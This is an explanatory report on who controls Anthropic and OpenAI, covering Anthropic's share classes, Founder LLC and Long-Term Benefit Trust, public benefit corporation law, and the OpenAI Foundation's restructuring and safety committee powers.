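# Who holds authority in safety-focused AI companies, and how their leaders are held to account

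## What is in dispute when people ask who holds authority over AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies, meaning that they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Their founders feared what AI might do and decided to build it themselves. Founders, investors, employees, critics and governments now argue about who should have final authority over such companies. They often misunderstand each other because "authority" can mean control of the company as a legal entity, control of its models, or influence over the laws that apply to both.

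### Why people worried about AI chose to build it

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. They and other backers committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) announced that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Altman had made the case more bluntly that May in a private message to Musk, since published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first.

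Anthropic began in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. One founder quoted there said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. The Financial Times gave a compatible explanation in a 2021 report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, attributing the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

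Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years later, gave the fullest statement of the new company's reasoning. The company argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed an institution that trained such models and also put safety first. Anthropic acknowledged that this work, though done for safety, could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

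Altman's argument was about who develops the technology first, and Anthropic's was about what researchers can learn while developing it. To accept either argument, outsiders have to believe that these particular people will handle the technology better than whoever would otherwise have it. Acting on either one also requires a great deal of money. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its founders thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Investors who supply that money usually want some control in return.

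### Three kinds of authority

Legal control of a company is the power to choose its board of directors and, through the board, its chief executive. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under its prospectus, Amodei and six other people hold 50.1% of the votes through an entity called Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that buyers of the public shares cannot outvote them.

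Control over the models is the power to decide how a company trains a system, what the system will and won't do, and who may use it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude later, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic made both decisions itself, though many people might have wanted Claude released sooner or held back longer.

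AI companies influence public policy indirectly, through lawmakers and officials. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was pressing for tighter controls on exports of AI chips, while Altman was presenting AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. A company can have this kind of influence without getting its way, and even when it does get its way, its influence is hard to measure. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, called this the conversion of self-regulation into state policy. The terms plainly suited the companies, but that alone doesn't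 show that lobbying produced them, since an administration averse to regulation might have offered the same terms unasked.

A reform aimed at one of these powers can leave the others unchanged. If Anthropic's founders gave up their votes, a different set of shareholders would choose the board, but the public would gain no say over which models the company released.

### Few people, or few companies

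"Concentration of power" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that few people make the decisions within a company, or that few companies matter in an industry.

OpenAI's founders ran into the first problem early. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide when the right use wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. Two years later the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected to the control Musk wanted. They wrote to him in September 2017 that the proposed structure offered a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind,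 might create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that OpenAI's structure should not allow one either. Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes.

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei spoke mostly about the second problem. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Angelo describes AI development as dominated by a handful of laboratories in the United States and China. Altman has voiced much the same worry about a few powerful players, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

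Reducing one kind of concentration can worsen the other. Each new competitor makes the industry less concentrated, but if its founder keeps all the votes, it also adds one more powerful company controlled by one person. Altman's 2015 plan was somewhat similar. It proposed a counterweight to Google with five people in charge.

### Boards, votes and shares

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. People who invest money in a company therefore tend to gain control over it. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that investors in venture-backed startups usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and that as a group they often end up with most of the votes. They can then influence who manages the company, what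 it spends and whether it is put up for sale.

Founders can raise money without losing control by issuing different classes of shares. Suppose a company has 90 Class A shares with one vote each and 10 Class B shares with ten votes each, and every share has the same claim on profits. The Class B holders own 10% of the company but cast 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. If a simple majority elects the board, they choose all of it. This kind of voting control is common in technology companies, but it existed before them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, finds a precedent for Anthropic's version at the New York Times.

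A class of shares can also give its holders the right to elect certain directors but almost no claim on profits. The holders then have power over the board but little to gain financially from using it.

People who hold formal power may not be able to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was chief executive again five days later.

### What a public benefit corporation must do, and who can make it

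Directors of an ordinary company owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. This is a problem for a company whose founders say they will sometimes put safety ahead of profit, because a shareholder might sue over the lost profit.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's current operating company, which sits under a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's stated purpose has changed slightly. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later wording is "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

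Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* protects directors well. A director who balances the competing interests has met the duty to shareholders if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could meet this low standard while delaying a profitable model for safety's sake, and could probably also meet it while releasing the model over its safety team's objections.

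The public can't sue over the balance, because the directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people whom the purpose is meant to benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

For Anthropic the difference is enormous. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion, which would have made a 2% stake worth about $19 billion. On 20 November it completed its public offering at $83 a share, and at that price about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough. A pension fund or one wealthy critic could now meet the threshold. The plaintiffs would still have to satisfy the usual rules for shareholder suits and show that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

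The reporting rules give shareholders little help. A PBC must send them a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose, but its own board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. Going public adds a competing pressure, since new investors will expect profits. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) therefore presented the share sale as a test of Anthropic's founding commitment.

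A nonprofit's founding purpose is not easy to enforce in court either. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but in May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. A trial lawyer told Axios that this left open the main question of how far a nonprofit may restructure itself after making commitments to donors and the public (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, made the broader point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that for-profit corporations run by people like Musk and Altman were developing a hugely important technology with no government-led initiative behind it.

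Public benefit corporation (PBC) law lets directors favour the mission but does little to make them do so. Founders who want stronger protection for the mission can add a mission guardian, a person or body with power inside the company to protect its purpose, even against investors. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect directors through a special class of shares. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation. A guardian's strength depends on what it can do without anyone else's consent, and on who can replace it or change its powers.

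### Three questions to put to a leader's statement

Because the courts offer so little recourse, much of the argument about these companies is about what their leaders have said. Critics who call a leader dishonest often mean one of three separate things: that a statement was false, that it contradicted what the leader had said before, or that the company did not act on it.

Amodei's remark about concentrated power shows how the answers can diverge. His factual claim, that a few people lead companies of fast-growing importance, is true. The remark was also consistent with his January 2026 essay, in which he warned that personal fortunes in the trillions would bring outsize political influence. The evidence on conduct is mixed. Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but eight months after the interview, the company's prospectus gave seven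 people a majority of the votes. A critic can fairly say that giving away money is different from giving away votes. A defender can answer that Amodei's discomfort was about the industry, and that founders with a majority can keep outside investors from overriding the mission.

OpenAI's early promise of openness should be treated the same way. Its 2015 announcement said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish". Twenty-two days later Sutskever, the research director, told Musk and Altman by email that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The announcement had set no end date, so the email doesn't make it false, but it does show that one of the announcement's two named authors expected the policy to lapse. No reader could have guessed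 this. By March 2016 Brockman, the other author, was drafting an answer for a magazine's fact-checker in which he acknowledged that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. Whether OpenAI acted on the promise depends on what it went on to publish, so the emails can't settle that question.

Charges of inconsistency depend on a reliable record of the earlier statement. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capability, and then released models that did. Published statements are easier to check than impressions given in conversation, but even their wording can differ between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the day OpenAI launched, quotes a sentence from its launch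 statement expressing the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". As of June 2026, the same sentence on OpenAI's website ended "as possible". The two texts alone don't show whether someone at OpenAI later removed the word "safely" or Conn was working from a slightly different draft.

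## Who controls Anthropic?

Two small groups choose Anthropic's directors: seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). The investors who bought shares in November 2026 belong to neither group, though they paid a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported.

Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares, a little under 6% of the company, at $83 each in this initial public offering (IPO). The sale has closed, so the new voting arrangements are now in force. Anthropic first disclosed them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and then in a final prospectus.

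### Five classes of shares

Classes A and N carry a claim on profits. Classes F, T and E carry only votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, at one vote a share and 49.9% of the total between them | A full share of profits |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
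| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Under the pre-offering charter, common shareholders elected two of the three, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors holding preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. All three seats now go to the general vote, where Founder LLC has a majority by itself, so the offering gave the founders the deciding vote over the seat investors used to fill.

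Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together, these stakes make up more than a quarter of a company worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price, but they carry no general vote. Class N shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The new votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, so such a sale would dilute other Class A holders without affecting the founders' majority.

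Companies without votes can still have leverage through contracts. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in contracts filed with Anthropic's S-1 that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Still, if the board held back a profitable model, Anthropic could miss a revenue target and lose money it was counting on, and founder control would not prevent that.

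### How the founders vote their share

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). A cofounder therefore has a share of control only if they belong to the LLC.

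Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, published in August 2026. A month later, the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

The seven founders vote the Class F share as a block, rather than each controlling part of the 50.1%. A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote it. With all seven in place, a majority is four, so the Amodei siblings need the support of two other founders.

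If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A splits 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, Class F does too, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the other shareholders, so the founders have good reason to settle their differences in private.

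Departures concentrate power further. The Class F share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. If three are left, two form a majority and could cast 50.1% of the company's votes. Issuing more Class A stock wouldn't give outsiders more power, because new shares can't dilute the founders' percentage (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

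### Two per cent of the company, half of the votes

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, so the seven founders' combined 1.68 billion shares are about 10% of the company.

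After the seven founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 336 million shares, or 2% of the company, but Founder LLC will still have 50.1% of the general votes. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling share of votes. If all seven did so, they would have voting control while owning 0.2% of Anthropic.

In an ordinary dual-class company, Class B holders can lose control by giving away shares, because Class B shares usually become Class A when their owner disposes of them. In the earlier example, ten Class B shares with ten votes each outvoted 90 Class A shares. If the Class B holders gave away eight of their ten shares, they would have only 20 votes out of 118, or 17%. Anthropic's founders also start with 10% of the shares, but they cannot lose their majority by giving shares away.

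The founders' total share of the vote is higher than 50.1%, because they also vote their own Class A stock. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in Class N stock, which leaves at most about 11.3 billion Class A shares. The founders own at least 15% of those, which adds about seven percentage points to their vote. This should shrink to one or two points as they give their shares away.

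It may shrink more slowly than that. Someone who gives shares to charity usually gives up the votes too, but Rijo found that two charities holding Anthropic shares have given the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable proxies to vote those shares.

An outsider who bought a tenth of all Class A stock would have 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%, of the general votes. Even if every other Class A holder, including the founders, voted the same way, they would together have 49.9% and still lose to Class F. The outsider would have the most influence if Founder LLC deadlocked, because Class F would then mirror the Class A vote and the same stake would count for 10%.

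### Who the trustees are and how they get there

Anthropic created the Trust to make up for the weakness in public benefit corporation law described earlier. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public interest when their decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic.

The Trust has five seats, and four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus, as Lichtenberg reported:

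- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was earlier a managing director at GiveWell, which assesses charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Anthropic announced the appointment in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, a few days before the S-1. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, observed that the offering would put the company's unusual governance under growing pressure.

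According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. With four in office, three votes are enough to fill the fifth seat. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is no longer a trustee, it said the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Neither notice nor consultation gives the company a veto, but both give it a chance to object before the trustees commit to a choice.

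Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article published by KSL. The independent Trust therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

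Another complaint is that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. Anthropic's S-1 describes them as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. The Trust's early members included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation. Both had left by the end of May 2024, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by a critic of the company, pointed out that nobody had replaced them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

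That may be a reasonable design, since a trustee's main job is to pick directors, and a former central banker has presumably had practice judging people who run large institutions. But the directors the trustees picked aren't AI specialists either. They are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In October, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving that products are safe before selling them, but in a technical dispute about a model, the committee would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told it.

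### What the Trust can do

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The power to remove them matters as much as the power to elect them, because the Trust can unseat a director who starts to side with management.

Zinner reports that the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of the four seats. The trustees can therefore be sure of filling only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

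Under Anthropic's S-1, trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. They don't approve individual models or decide what Claude will refuse to do. A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The two descriptions are compatible if the Trust stops decisions through the board. The Trust has no power of its own to halt a model's release. A trustee who wanted to halt one would have to persuade the Trust's directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would.

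Trustees can use even this indirect power only if they know the company's plans in advance. The charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Either could put the technology permanently outside the board's control, so notice afterwards would be almost useless. Releasing a new model to customers is not among the examples.

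Trustees can also advise the board and speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the Trust. Anthropic has promised to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

### A board vote with a full table and with an empty chair

Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a model that Dario Amodei wants to release. With all seven directors present, the four whom the Trust elected can impose the delay by four votes to three. But if one of them sides with the Amodeis and the remaining director, the release goes ahead by the same margin.

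Suppose one of the Trust's seats is vacant and the board splits three to three on the delay. Under the charter that loops examined in October, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei would break this tie for his own side. To win, the Trust's directors would need to persuade one of the other three to vote with them.

In the months before the offering, the Trust had elected only three of the board's six sitting directors, and the chief executive decided tied votes. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not found a successor by early October. Anthropic could still accurately tell investors that the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees share responsibility for the lack of a majority because they could have appointed someone at any time.

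Amodei would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him, and so lose the casting vote. He would still keep his job if the vote tied three to three, because a tied motion fails.

If the listed company has kept the tie-break, a vacancy among the Trust's seats effectively gives the chief executive an extra vote. The additional approval for one seat therefore matters, because whoever can withhold it may be able to keep the board at three against three.

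### Who can change or end the Trust

Morley and colleagues, writing as Anthropic's lawyers in 2023, described three ways to amend the Trust's terms. Trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a "failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees.

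The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. By November 2025 it had reached 85% of voting power, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-made reference site. At that level, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the Trust by withholding them. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, which couldn't count toward the 85%.

Critics thought the failsafe might defeat the purpose of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because a body meant to resist investors is of little use if they can dismiss it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. It couldn't settle the matter because Anthropic hadn't published the Trust Agreement, which contained the details.

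The charter of September 2026 also left it unclear whether other shareholders could override the Trust. In the charter, loops found no provision that let them do so. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October. The Voting Agreement, also unpublished, might also have limited how the Trust chose directors. In the post, loops urged Anthropic to release both agreements.

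Nineteen days later Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among them, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so the complaint that the Trust Agreement is secret no longer holds. The complaint was fair until then, because Anthropic had cited the Trust as evidence of its good intentions since 2023, and for three years outsiders could not check its most important clause. A smaller question is whether the Voting Agreement is still in force. Rijo's inventory includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but no Voting Agreement. Private companies often end such agreements when they list their shares, so it may no longer bind anyone.

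The offering changed who can overrule the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the full S-1, the founders and employees can do so together, the founders through their Class F share and the employees through Class E, which Popular AI says carries a vote on specified protections. Outside shareholders can no longer threaten the Trust through a general vote, because they can't win one.

Critics worried in 2023 that investors would override the Trust if it cost them money. Investors would now need the founders' approval to do this, but the new arrangement is open to another criticism. The Trust is also supposed to be a check on the founders, who run Anthropic, and their approval is now one of the two needed to override it.

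How much protection the second key gives depends on the staff. Many of them joined because of the company's mission, and they know far more about its conduct than a pension fund does. They might well refuse to help founders who had plainly abandoned that mission. But the founders are their employers, and Rijo found that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. An engineer who thought Anthropic had become reckless and left for a competitor would therefore lose the vote, and the employees who stayed would on average be more content with the founders.

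### Why the founders wanted control, and what it costs

Anthropic's stated reason for giving its co-founders control is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. The company expects markets to push it towards short-term profit, and wants people with other priorities to be able to refuse.

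If a listed company delays a model for safety reasons, its share price may fall the same day. Shareholders could respond by backing a rival slate of directors, or a buyer who promised to move faster. Founders who are giving away most of their wealth have less to gain from a higher price than most shareholders do, but with $20 billion each before the gifts, they still care about it.

This argument doesn't explain why the Trust was not enough. It already had the right to elect a majority of the board, and investors can't vote its directors out. The best answer is that founder control closes two gaps in the Trust's power. First, the board doesn't decide everything, because Delaware law generally gives shareholders a vote on mergers and charter changes. Second, without Class F, investors would have elected three directors, who would have had a majority if one director from the Trust's side joined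 them.

However, the arrangement protects the founders from all shareholders, including those who think the founders are neglecting safety. If Anthropic had wanted only to keep hostile investors out, it could have done so just as well by giving the 50.1% to the Trust, or by requiring the trustees' agreement before Founder LLC voted on a merger. Under the current arrangement, if a pension fund proposed more outside testing of Claude, four people could defeat the proposal.

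Founder control is familiar to investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These numbers should reassure someone who bought Anthropic shares for the return, but they have little bearing on whether founders with secure control take better care of the public, as Anthropic claims its founders do.

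KSL reports that when the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly dropped this system because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders. It also makes a hostile takeover harder, since a new owner can replace only about a third of the board each year. After the lapse, Class A holders would fill the three seats that Founder LLC controls today. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Trustees not chosen by any shareholder, employee or public official would select most of the board.

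## Who controls OpenAI?

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

### How the nonprofit kept control

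From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit arm directly. Investors' returns were capped, any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI had reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement by having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

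OpenAI's restructuring plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit has assets, because both officials oversee charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, worked with her. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October that year.

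The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who had objected to the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and has approval rights on safety and security |
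| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in equity | 26% of the equity and a right to more shares later |

The outcome left the nonprofit much better off than the proposal would have, but clearly worse off than before. Investors evidently found it acceptable. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, notes that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

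### A quarter of the shares and all of the appointments

The Foundation's power to choose directors comes from a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.) The Foundation's wealth comes from its ordinary stake, which was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. Its percentage of the company has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation now owns about 22% (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Its Class N rights don't depend on the size of its ordinary stake, so the Foundation, like Anthropic's founders, could give up most of its ordinary shares and still choose directors.

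Unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025, its equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that this total made it the largest charity in the United States.

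At the restructuring, the Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Starting from a valuation of about $500 billion, the company would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution. That temptation would exist even without the warrant, because a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company has an interest in that company's growth.

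Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

Suppose every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation uses a 26% stake to defend a director. The other shareholders hold 74%, so about 90% of their votes would have to go against the director. If the Foundation's stake is 22%, the figure is about 86%. The other shareholders would probably not reach either level except in a scandal.

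The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation considers removing a company director, those nine are judging either themselves or a colleague. *Not For Private Gain* argued that the Foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless" if directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the company.

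### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's commitments to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a 28-clause contract. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else they balance profit and purpose, like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. A director who votes to hold back a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to justify the lost revenue, because directors aren't allowed to consider it.

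This rule doesn't always favour caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early serves that mission, perhaps by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. Altman made a similar argument about Google in 2015. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security matters, and Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as those about lobbying.

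Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) inside the Foundation and requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's remit covers the development and deployment of models. Its exact limits depend on that contract and on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, though it had promised California a copy of the contract.

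Under clause 10, the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the materials directors regularly receive and any other safety information they see. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post throughout.

Clause 11 lets the SSC require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority.

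OpenAI also agreed to slightly reduce the overlap between the boards. Clause 14 gave it one year to have a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Clause 17 requires the company to publish an account of its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which goes beyond Delaware's reporting rules. Ebrahim points out that the company's board still decides what the account includes.

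The Attorney General's main protection against a change in control is clause 19. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

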